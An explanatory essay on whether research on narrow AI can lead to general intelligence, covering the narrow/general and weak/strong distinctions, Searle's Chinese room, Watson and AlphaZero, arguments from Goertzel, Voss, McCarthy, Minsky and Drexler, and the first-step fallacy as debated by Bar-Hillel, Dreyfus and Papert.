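# Whether research on narrow AI can lead to general intelligence: the evidence from question answering

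## What narrow, weak, strong and general AI mean

Until recently, nearly every working system in artificial intelligence (AI) did one job, such as playing chess or searching documents. Researchers have long disagreed about whether work on such systems can lead to a machine with general intelligence, one that can handle a wide range of tasks. The dispute became pressing in February 2011, when IBM's question answering computer, Watson, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in a televised match. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600 (PBS, *Watson Wins*, 2011).

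Reactions to the win differed. IBM's company history, *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, calls the system an important step toward machines that understand and respond to everyday questions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy* that even a scaled-up Watson would not have humanlike intelligence. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, told the same magazine that the goal had been "to simply solve a task". It is hard to tell how much these views conflict, because "understanding", "humanlike" and "solving a task" belong to different questions. The terms narrow, weak, strong and general AI should keep those questions separate, but most people use them too loosely for that.

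### What a system can do

Narrow AI is a system that performs one task, or a fixed set of tasks, and that people must rework before it can do others. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the phrase in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes his definition of it as AI that "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence" and does so at least as well as humans. A narrow system can therefore be very good at its task. A pocket calculator, which is about as narrow as a device can be, does arithmetic better than any person.

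In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023) describes a narrow system as one that cannot apply what it has learned to contexts very different from those it has encountered, or interpret its task in light of the wider world. A system can cover many subjects and still be narrow. Watson, for example, took questions on history, science, geography, sports and literature, but it performed the same task with all of them.

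General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that handles a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not foresee. Google DeepMind, in a 2025 statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Goertzel's account requires varied goals, varied environments, and the ability to apply knowledge from one problem to another, with no essential reference to humans. Pei Wang's introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), lists several readings of "general". Some researchers mean a system that can solve every problem humans can solve, some mean one that can solve every problem a computer could in principle solve, and some, including Wang, mean one that can at least try any problem that can be represented to it. Critics sometimes attack a fourth reading, that AGI would solve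 all problems whatsoever, but according to Wang no AGI researcher has proposed that.

Whether research on narrow AI can lead to general intelligence depends a good deal on what "general intelligence" means. If it means matching people on a long list of tasks, researchers could conceivably get there by solving one task at a time. But if it means coping with tasks that are not on the list, solving more listed tasks would not obviously help.

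There is also no sharp line between narrow and general AI. Goertzel notes that no real system, human beings included, has unlimited generality, since every one learns some things far more easily than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that generality doesn't fit on a single scale, because there are too many possible goals and environments and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. One can still call a chess program narrower than a person, because it is narrower on almost any weighting anyone would propose.

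### Whether it has a mind

The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where they describe views about computers and minds rather than the range of tasks a system can do. Weak AI is the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer is a mind, that it literally understands, and that its program explains how people understand. Searle rejected strong AI but had no objection to weak AI.

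The main example was a question answering system. Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In Searle's illustration, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader infers that he did not. Schank's programs could make such inferences because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story.

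Searle replied with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, going by their shapes alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. Even if the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that because the man does everything a computer running the program would do, running the program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

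In 2011 Searle applied the argument to Watson in a *Wall Street Journal* article, parts of which the blogger Brad Warthen reproduced in *Just FYI*. Searle wrote that Watson's symbols mean nothing to Watson because it has no way to get from symbols to meanings. The argument doesn't depend on how many things Watson could do, or on the fact that Schank's programs handled little beyond restaurants. Searle held that it applied to any computer simulation of human mental life, so it would be equally strong or weak against a computer that could run a hospital.

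So narrow against general concerns what a system can do, and weak against strong concerns whether it has a mind. The two are independent if every combination is coherent, and each one has an example:

- Narrow, without a mind: an adding machine. This case is real. Searle uses it as a clear instance of something that understands nothing.
- General, without a mind: a robot that behaves like a person across a large range of situations, while a man inside produces all of the behaviour by matching symbols he cannot read. This case is hypothetical. Searle calls such a robot "an ingenious mechanical dummy".
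- Narrow, with a mind: a robot sheepdog that has a dog's feelings and desires but can do nothing except herd sheep, and cannot learn to. This too is hypothetical. It adapts a suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language.
- General, with a mind: a human being, whom Searle counts as a thinking machine. An artificial example is still hypothetical. Searle's is a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like ours.

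The last example needs a qualification because strong AI, strictly speaking, is a claim about programs. Searle thought that an artificial nervous system might think because of its physical powers, whatever program one could describe it as running. Such a machine would have a mind, but strong AI would still be false. People also use "a strong AI" more loosely to mean any artificial system with a mind, and the four combinations follow that use.

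Many philosophers and computer scientists reject the second example. They answer Searle that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Kurzweil, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among them, holds that a system that appears able to understand Chinese would have to understand it. If that is right, a machine with fully general abilities might always have a mind. But this would be a fact about how ability and mind are related, and the two words would still differ in meaning, just as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" differ in meaning even if every animal that has one has the other.

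### How the terms ran together

Kurzweil took one word from each pair, using "strong AI" for machines that match or exceed human intelligence and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel suggests in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "weak", the natural opposite of "strong", was unattractive because it seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built existing systems and did not suit a chess player as strong as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* offers another explanation. People usually assume that consciousness is either a precondition of general intelligence or a result of it, so there seems little point in separating the two.

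Reference works now often treat "strong AI" and "weak AI" as equivalent to general and narrow AI. EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, for example, gives them as alternative names. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland is more careful in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*, pointing out that AGI could still count as weak AI, since a machine might have general abilities without having a mind. Goertzel's account of the terminology also blurs Searle's meaning a little. It describes strong AI as the hypothesis that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as though it had one. That is closer to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, that a computer which can pass for human in typed conversation should count as intelligent, than to Searle's claim about programs. Because the terms are used in both ways, "Watson is only weak AI" may mean that Watson does one task, which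 anyone can check, or that it has no mind, which can't be settled by its quiz scores.

The term AGI has avoided the question of consciousness since its first known use. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races, the physicist Mark Gubrud described "artificial general intelligence" that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and take over essentially any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence. Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious", as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

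The phrase did not catch on then. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). Wang and Peter Voss, who both wrote chapters for the book, also took part in the discussion. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In a 2007 article summarised by Proulx (2007), Goertzel preferred the new term because "strong AI" already had Searle's meaning, and "human-level AI" set a standard that is hard to define and may not be the highest possible. According to Wang, many of the researchers who adopted "AGI" used it for what "AI" had originally meant, and the G was added because "AI" had come to mean work on specific problems.

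### A test for narrowness

Goertzel suggests testing whether a system is narrow by changing its task or circumstances slightly and seeing whether a person has to reprogram or reconfigure it before it performs well again.

A chess program such as Deep Blue can handle a new opponent or an unusual opening because it can work out replies to positions it has never met. If the object of the game changed so that the first player to lose all their pieces won, a club player would need one sentence of explanation and would improve after a clumsy game or two. Deep Blue cannot be given an explanation, so it would go on protecting its pieces until programmers rewrote the part that scores positions. For a wider board or a new piece, they would also have to rewrite the rules for legal moves and perhaps change the hardware, since the machine contained custom "chess chips", which the computer scientist Scott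 Aaronson (2011) recalls IBM emphasizing.

A system that learns from examples does not automatically pass the test. If engineers must collect new games and train the system again, a person is still doing the adapting. Fjelland reports that DeepMind's learning methods, which succeeded at Go and at several Atari video games, coped badly with changes in the environment and sometimes failed after tiny ones. To pass the test, a system would have to learn the new rule itself, either by being told it or by playing.

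The weak point is the phrase "a little", since somebody has to decide which changes are small, and that choice can easily be unfair. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that an autonomous car would fail at a chess tournament, but also that people fail at nearly everything in the deep sea and are poor at echolocation by a dolphin's standards. It seems best to make the same change for the program and for a person, and to try many changes before drawing a conclusion. The answer will then be a matter of degree, though Deep Blue is clearly narrow.

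### Three meanings of "futile"

Critics who call narrow AI futile generally mean that research on it is futile as a route to general intelligence. Hardly any of them deny that it has practical uses. Fjelland, for example, argues that AGI is impossible in principle but still finds the progress of special-purpose AI impressive. The criticism can mean at least three things.

Fjelland holds that narrow systems cannot grow into general ones, writing that "Advances in ANI are not advances in AGI", where ANI is artificial narrow intelligence. Kurzweil instead expected narrow AI to "continue to become less narrow" as engineers refined and combined their methods.

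A second, much stronger claim is that narrow research yields no methods, components or lessons that general AI could use. Goertzel accepts the first claim but rejects this one when discussing language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Goertzel counts them as narrow in an extended sense, and argues that improving them step by step is not a workable route to human-level AGI with the computing power anyone could realistically obtain. But in the same paper, Goertzel accepts that researchers can learn about general intelligence from these models and that they could form significant parts of a more general system.

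The third claim is that narrow research draws effort away from better routes to general intelligence. Wang describes how mainstream AI turned from general-purpose systems to problems in particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original goal had proved so difficult. That was a loss only if the same people could have achieved more otherwise. The claim might be true even if narrow systems would eventually become general, because another route might have been quicker. If they never would, the claim might still be false because nobody had a better idea to work on.

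People seldom say which of the three they mean. Goertzel quotes the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun as saying, "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." This could mean that language models will never lead to AGI, or that too many researchers are pursuing them. Replying that a future AGI might well contain a language model would not answer either complaint.

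## The argument that general intelligence needs a different kind of research

People who say that narrow systems cannot grow into general ones usually rely on an idea that Goertzel named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. By Goertzel's account, many researchers had discussed it long before then. The hypothesis holds that creating and studying AI systems with "sufficiently broad" scope (for example, human-level or greater) and "strong generalization capability" is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying systems with significantly narrower scope and weaker generalisation.

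Most researchers in the community around the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, have assumed some version of the hypothesis that general intelligence needs a different kind of research. People who took up AGI after the recent successes of neural networks more often expect to reach it by improving present systems step by step.

The hypothesis does not by itself make narrow research futile. Designing aeroplanes is a different kind of work from designing bicycles, yet the Wright brothers were bicycle makers, and the propellers of their first aeroplane ran on chains and sprockets. To get from "different in kind" to "cannot lead there" takes an argument. Different writers have supplied different parts of it, and put together it runs as follows:

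1. General intelligence consists in adapting to what a system's designers did not foresee.
2. In a narrow system, the designers supply that adaptation.
3. So improving a narrow system adds skill without adding the ability to adapt.
4. So no series of such improvements reaches general intelligence.

### Whether general intelligence is the ability to adapt

Peter Voss, who helped choose the term AGI, defined general intelligence as the set of skills, tied to no particular subject, that let a system learn many subjects. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) also describes it as "the ability to learn anything". By this definition, a general system need not know any law at the start, but it must be able to learn some.

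A system's generality is better judged by whether it can handle kinds of task that neither its built-in knowledge nor its training covered than by whether it can handle tasks its designers didn't foresee. By the second test, if two teams wrote the same program, it would count as less general for the team that had imagined more uses for it. The tasks have to be of new kinds, because even Deep Blue handled chess positions that nobody had foreseen.

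Some definitions of intelligence don't mention adaptation. In a 2007 definition that Goertzel discusses, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter equate a system's intelligence with the reward it would earn across all computable environments in which the total reward stays finite, with simpler environments counting for more. The formula is intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V, where the sum runs over the environments, V is the reward the system can expect in each one, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with K = 10 therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with K = 20.

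On this definition, a program that gets better at chess and no worse at anything else becomes very slightly more intelligent in general, because chess is one of the environments in the sum. There is then no sharp line between skill and general intelligence, which is not what the core AGI hypothesis would lead one to expect. But the system still has to adapt, because it is not told which environment it is in. A collection of specialist programs would score well only if some part of it could work out from the first observations and rewards which specialist to use, and could manage when none of them was suitable.

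Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single ability. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people are predisposed to perform several fairly specific intellectual operations. Seeing, grasping with five fingers, following speech and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence, but they don't obviously have much else in common. If this is right, there may be no single ingredient that narrow systems lack.

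That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks of adaptability as an all-purpose faculty, but a more modest version of the claim is compatible with it. Human abilities may well be a patchwork left by evolution, yet people learn to drive cars and fill in tax returns, which evolution cannot have prepared them for specifically. According to Goertzel and Voss, narrow systems lack whatever mixture of abilities makes this possible. But the patchwork view also makes it easier to believe that engineers could build such a mixture one piece at a time.

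### Who does the adapting

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, gave the clearest statement of the claim that designers do a narrow system's adapting for it. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) uses "informatic situation" to mean the kinds of information and methods of reasoning available to a person, an animal or a program. In a bounded informatic situation, somebody has decided in advance what to take into account. People are normally in what McCarthy calls the common-sense informatic situation, where nobody has decided this and any fact might turn out to matter.

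MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, worked in a bounded situation. It could represent diseases, symptoms and drugs, but not doctors, events in time or even patients, since it dealt with only one at a time. A doctor therefore could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. A medical student who heard this would reconsider, but programmers would have had to add patients and dates to what MYCIN could represent, and write rules about them, before it could use the information.

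McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* illustrates the common-sense situation with a physics exam that asks students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants them to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom and calculate the height from the difference. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. A program that marks only the intended answer would be easy to write, but marking the others takes knowledge of falling bodies, shadows and how people bargain. Nobody can list beforehand everything that an answer might draw on, so a person would have to extend the program each time a student thought of something new.

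When a bounded system leaves out something important, people redesign it "from the outside", as McCarthy puts it. Nobody can redesign a human being this way, so humans must be able to take in new phenomena themselves, and McCarthy thought a human-level machine would need the same ability. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, had already called programs like MYCIN "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended.

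Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, think that even researchers who want general intelligence find it hard to stop doing their systems' adapting for them. They distinguish internal intelligence, a system's own ability to solve problems and adapt, from external intelligence, which belongs to the programmer or data scientist. People want to show as much progress as they can as quickly as they can, and the quickest way to do better on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items used to compare systems) is often to add external intelligence. Voss and Jovanović call this the "Narrow AI Trap" and think it threatens even projects with a sound theory, a good team and enough money.

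Suppose a question answering system does badly on questions beginning "How long". Its makers read the failures, notice that most of the right answers are lengths of time, and add a rule that favours phrases such as "six weeks". The score goes up, but the makers noticed the pattern and thought of the rule, and the system is no better at noticing the next pattern.

This describes hand-written programs well. It fits machine learning less well, because a neural network learns to tell cats from dogs without anyone writing the rules. Voss replies, in Towards Data Science's *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, that people still select and label the data, choose the network's design and tune its settings for each application. That is often true, but the amount of such work varies. A network that learns from raw text doesn't need hand-labeled data, and a network that serves many applications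 doesn't need to be redesigned for each one. Voss and Jovanović would still object that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge before anyone uses it, rather than by dealing with the world as it goes along. Even so, the share of the adapting that people do depends on the particular system, and it may be different for the system's successors.

### Whether improvements can add the ability to adapt

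Even if designers do all of a system's adapting today, their improvements could still make it more adaptable. Instead of adding the rule about lengths of time, the designers of the question answering system could have programmed it to compare its wrong answers with the right ones and adjust what it looked for. That might have raised its score on the same benchmark just as much, and the system would have done some of the adapting that people used to do for it.

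The argument therefore needs the further claim that people who work on narrow tasks make changes of the rule-writing sort rather than the other sort. Voss and Jovanović give a plausible reason why they often would, which is the pressure for quick results. But they also write that avoiding the trap takes "careful discipline", which implies that people can avoid it. Despite its title, Voss's own article opens with a softer answer, "Not really. Not likely."

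Voss has another reason to expect narrow work to stay narrow. He writes that on the kinds of problem researchers now pursue, a hard-coded program that people designed for the problem "will always outperform a generalist". If that were so, anyone competing for a high score would have to specialise.

The history of game-playing programs counts against "always". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had refined by hand for years. DeepMind had removed human knowledge and got a stronger player that was also easier to adapt to other games. AlphaZero was still narrow, since people had to supply the rules and retrain it for each game. But research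 on board games had produced a program that took far less rework to move from Go to chess than Deep Blue would have taken to move from chess to Go.

The conclusion that no series of improvements can reach general intelligence holds only if every improvement adds exactly nothing to the ability to adapt. If some add a little, the total could be large, and the argument doesn't rule that out. AlphaZero suggests that some do add a little. The argument then supports only a weaker conclusion, that accumulating knowledge of particular tasks will not produce general intelligence, and that a field that rewards high scores will accumulate a lot of such knowledge.

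Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, take a position between the two camps. They argue that step-by-step mainstream research cannot "erode the mountain of AGI" until somebody finds a good starting point, after which they expect steady progress. One of their main reasons is that nobody has a clear mathematical account of qualities such as flexibility, creativity and autonomy. This reason also seems to weaken their argument, because without such an account it is hard to be sure that current research won't lead to general intelligence.

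### Teaching one system instead of building many

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, objected to special-purpose systems for a more practical reason. In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?*, he argued that real human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the work that people do for pay. He proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). His sample of jobs included paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, tour guide and marriage counsellor. It came from a list of more than 1,500, according to the slides for his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

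Nilsson recommended building one general-purpose, "educable" system that could learn any of these jobs, rather than a separate system for each. It would start with "minimal, although extensive" capabilities, including the ability to improve through learning, and people would then teach it. In the 2008 lecture he quoted Turing's observation that a universal computer can be programmed to do every job, so there is no need to engineer a different machine for each. Nilsson's proposal would replace much of that programming with teaching.

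If such a system worked, it would save an enormous amount of effort. But in 2005 nobody knew what to build into it, whereas a team that wanted to automate proofreading knew where to begin. The description "minimal, although extensive" gave little guidance.

Nilsson's test also doesn't require the kind of system he recommended. A large collection of special-purpose programs would pass it if together they did the jobs. He therefore argues that specialised systems are a bad strategy, without ruling out that they could eventually reach human-level AI. In the lecture he reviewed the field's work on game playing, theorem proving, speech recognition and expert judgement, and asked whether some combination of these skills would produce human-level AI. He didn't claim to know which approach would succeed, and told the students they would have to wait and see.

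Those who think adaptation is essential reply that even an ordinary job is more than a list of tasks. A home health aide may arrive to find the patient on the floor, the medicine missing and a neighbour at the door. A program that could handle only what its designers had listed would not do the job acceptably. If that is true of most jobs, a collection of narrow programs would fail the employment test after all, or at least get stuck at a low fraction of jobs.

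### Widening narrow systems

In the 2005 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Kurzweil expected narrow systems to get past such limits gradually, as engineers refined existing methods, developed new algorithms, and combined several methods in "intricate architectures". AI applications would then cover broader domains, perform more flexibly, and "develop multiple ways of approaching each problem, just as humans do".

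Having several methods can make a system less brittle. Suppose that one part of a question answering system searches for passages that share words with the question, while another part looks up facts in a database. The search might fail on an oddly worded question that the database lookup handles easily, or the other way round. Combining these narrow methods would make the system slightly more adaptable, because it could answer some questions that neither part could have handled alone, even though its designers had not foreseen them.

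Goertzel and Voss could answer that people chose the methods and decided how to combine them, and would have to do so again for a new kind of task. It isn't clear how much Kurzweil disagrees. "New algorithms" might include the different approach to general intelligence that Goertzel is looking for. If somebody discovered such an approach, Kurzweil could say that narrow AI had become less narrow, and Goertzel could say that general AI had needed something qualitatively different. Their predictions differ only on what refining and combining the existing methods will achieve.

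The NESS (2024), a sceptics' site, reports that Goertzel thinks human-level AGI is likely by 2030, partly because, like Kurzweil, he extrapolates from the rapid growth of narrow AI. Goertzel accepts that these narrow systems are not themselves on a path to AGI, so he avoids the first-step fallacy, the error of taking an early success as proof that a path leads to the goal. But if narrow and general AI need different kinds of research, fast progress in one is only weak evidence about the other. His extrapolation is strongest where it relies on things that both kinds of research use, such as faster computers.

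### Assembling general intelligence from narrow parts

Another reply to the argument is that many narrow systems could be general together, so no single system has to become general. Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* proposed that human minds work this way. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks using an "agent", or simple mental process, called Builder, which does little except switch on other agents. One chooses a place to begin, another adds blocks and a third stops when the tower is high enough. Adding a block takes further agents for finding, grasping, moving and releasing it. None of these agents is intelligent on its own, and Minsky held that intelligence comes from the way a very large number of them work together.

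If Minsky was right, general intelligence can consist of narrow parts, because ours does. It is a separate question whether engineers can create it by joining parts that different teams built for different purposes. Minsky himself attributed much of mental growth to new ways of managing existing skills.

K. Eric Drexler's proposal is closer to engineering practice. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general intelligence as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform certain tasks and together cover whatever people want done, so no single system has to be an all-round mind. The collection would include services that develop new services when someone asks for something that no existing system can do.

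Drexler's idea directly challenges the claim that human designers have to supply the adaptation, because software would do the designers' work. The collection of systems could then adapt to new tasks even if no single system could.

AGI researchers generally answer that combining the parts is harder than building them. Voss argues that narrow systems use such different designs, algorithms and ways of representing data that people usually can't combine them, let alone get them to support one another. He adds that abilities a system lacks, such as learning from a single example or updating its memory as it runs, can't just be "bolted on". One reason is catastrophic forgetting, which Voss and Jovanović mention. When a neural network learns a new task, it may get much worse at the ones it learned before. A designer who wants a finished network to keep learning therefore has to change how it stores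 everything it has already learned.

Connecting the parts would not be enough either, as another of McCarthy's examples shows. A woman at the butcher's counter remembers that her son, who is flying in that afternoon, likes steak, and decides to check whether his plane is on time. An excellent shopping program and an excellent flight information program could each do half of this. But the system also needs a way to work out that the dinner depends on the flight. That ability cannot belong to either program, because next time the connection may be between the dinner and a strike or a power cut. It has to cover every subject that the other programs cover.

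Goertzel's own designs try to deal with this by putting the different processes into one architecture from the start. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a plan in which logical reasoning, program learning, the grouping of similar items and other processes share a store of knowledge. The aim is for one process to help when another gets stuck, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. For instance, a logical reasoner may have millions of possible next steps. A process that finds patterns could pick out the few that have been useful in similar cases, but only if it can read what the reasoner has stored.

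Drexler could reply that coordination is a service too. People already split the work of developing an AI system into gathering data, choosing a design, training and testing, and each of these might be narrow enough to automate separately. The AGI researchers would say that whatever decides what to build and recognises when the result is wrong has to deal with the unforeseen, so the collection would contain a general intelligence. If people kept that job, the approach would be open to McCarthy's complaint that researchers redefine AI by leaving to humans parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do. The main disagreement is therefore over whether coordination can itself be divided into narrow tasks.

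### What evidence would decide between them

One could test Kurzweil's thesis by repeating Goertzel's test for narrowness on successive generations of systems and checking whether the amount of human rework falls. Scores on the old task don't measure this. The amount of rework fell from Deep Blue to AlphaZero. Kurzweil would be right if refining and combining methods kept reducing it until a machine needed no more help than a person. If scores rose for years while the amount of rework stayed the same, that would support the argument against narrow research.

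Testers could give assembled systems tasks that need the parts in combinations nobody had planned, like the steak and the flight, and count how often a person had to write new code to connect them. They would also want to know which part connected the rest. If it was a single broad system that handled unfamiliar problems far better than the others, the AGI researchers would have been right about where the difficulty lay. If many limited coordinators did just as well, the result would support Minsky and Drexler.

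Goertzel notes that by 2023 users could connect GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to Wolfram Alpha, a calculating system that works on quite different principles. This weakens Voss's point about incompatible designs, because ordinary text can serve as a common format. It gives little support to the idea that narrow coordinators are enough, because the language model controlled when Wolfram Alpha was used and was much the broader of the two systems.

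These tests are difficult to run fairly. They require tasks that a system's training did not cover, and if the training material includes much of the internet, it is hard to be sure what it left out. That is one reason people can watch the same language model and disagree about it. Goertzel calls such models "closed-scope", meaning that their training material limits their range, though that range may be very wide.

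If general intelligence needs a different kind of research, that research should eventually produce better results. Voss and Jovanović favour cognitive architectures, designs that try to include all the main structures of a mind, but they admit that after several decades none has shown enough commercial promise to attract wide use or much money. They blame designs that were too modular and inefficient and lacked a deep theory of learning. They may be right, but Voss has a stake in the answer because he runs Aigo.ai, a company that is developing an alternative.

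The case against the mainstream approach depends largely on what its systems cannot do, and that keeps changing. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing purely from low-level processes such as those in neural networks. In 2023 he acknowledged that this was no longer true of language.

### What would follow for narrow research

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that improving narrow systems does not by itself produce a general one. A general system might still need what narrow research has produced, and most people who make the argument expect that it will. In IEET's *Watson* (2011), Goertzel called the technologies behind Watson "likely to be part of the story" of AGI. OpenCog, the AGI framework that Goertzel co-designed, combines symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods, which researchers have used on narrow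 problems for decades. Voss and Jovanović don't expect language models to grow into AGI, but suggest that they could help give a general system the broad knowledge it will need.

Nilsson thought much the same ten years before he proposed the employment test. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he predicted a new effort to build programs with general, humanlike competence, and expected these programs to use specialised ones as tools, "much like humans do". McCarthy believed that no amount of computing power would produce human-level intelligence without common sense. But once programs had common sense, he expected better computers and algorithms to make them more intelligent directly, so some of the work on narrow systems would become useful later.

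The argument also doesn't show that narrow research has drawn effort away from something better, since there may have been nothing better to work on. Voss and Jovanović do think effort has gone to the wrong place, but for a separate reason. In their view, researchers find it easier to make small gains on existing benchmarks than to take on difficult problems they don't yet know how to approach. Someone could agree and still believe, as Kurzweil does, that narrow systems will eventually become general.

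## What a narrow success says about progress towards general intelligence

People often call an impressive result from a narrow system a first step towards general intelligence. Sceptics object that nobody can know this without knowing where that line of research leads. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named this assumption the first-step fallacy after watching researchers become too optimistic about machine translation.

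### From translation to the monkey in the tree

In the 1950s researchers built mechanical dictionaries, programs that replaced the words of one language with words of another. Bar-Hillel recalled that fast progress in the first year made many of them feel that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. For example, a program that looks up each word separately can't determine whether "pen" means a writing instrument or an enclosure for pigs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) treated this story as typical of AI research as a whole. By his account, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and had mainly gained a better idea of how complicated language is.

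Bar-Hillel later generalized the point. In a talk to AI researchers, he said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe that the rest is only a matter of technical skill. He thought that getting a computer from not doing something at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the latest edition of a book from 1972, Dreyfus calls this criticism too generous. Bar-Hillel complained that researchers underestimated how far they had to go, which suggests that they were at least heading the right way. Dreyfus questioned whether they were. He argued that calling something even an easy first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal. He saw no such reason, and thought the steps might even be "strides in the opposite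 direction".

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early collection of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied, in what became his best-known illustration, that on this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the Moon. His example of this absurdity, given in a footnote, was the collection's description of BASEBALL, a program that answered questions in a very restricted vocabulary and grammar, as an "important initial step" towards discovering how understanding works.

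Dreyfus later changed the climber to a monkey, in a version he credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, traces the line to a 2007 article by Dreyfus, who repeated it in his 2012 history of first-step fallacies. There he described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement brings them closer to AI.

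The comparison works because the monkey does get closer to the Moon, and it could keep setting records by finding taller trees. But the tallest trees are a little over a hundred metres high, and nothing the monkey learns about branches will help it leave the atmosphere. In the same way, a research group might raise its score on a narrow task every year by a method that can't get anywhere near general intelligence.

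We know that a monkey climbing a tree won't reach the Moon because we know how high trees grow and how far away the Moon is. Nobody knows the corresponding facts about AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, points out that two hundred years ago no one could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because people didn't yet know how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth's gravity. Brooks is sure, however, that winged aircraft won't get there, which is true because wings need air. A sceptic who says that an AI method can't lead to general intelligence has to find a similar fact about that method, and the comparison with the Moon doesn't supply one.

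### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus in an angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Much of it is about Dreyfus's technical mistakes, but three of its arguments bear on the first-step fallacy.

Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions about matters of degree. "Can computers play chess?" has no good answer, because some computers can play to some extent, and researchers want to know how much better they can get. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time. But he had also argued that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and he placed chess beyond that limit. Deep Blue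 later showed how wrong he was about chess. That is evidence of a continuum between bad chess and excellent chess, though it doesn't show that the continuum extends beyond chess.

Papert also thought that Dreyfus misunderstood the purpose of the experiments. Researchers built limited programs to find out where the difficulties lay, so running into them was not a failure. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted only twelve seconds, but it was important because of the aircraft's design. Earlier designers had tried to make aircraft that were stable by themselves, whereas the Wrights made theirs unstable enough for a pilot to control. According to Papert, Greenblatt made a similar contribution by designing his chess program so that programmers could easily understand and change it, which people could not see just by watching it play.

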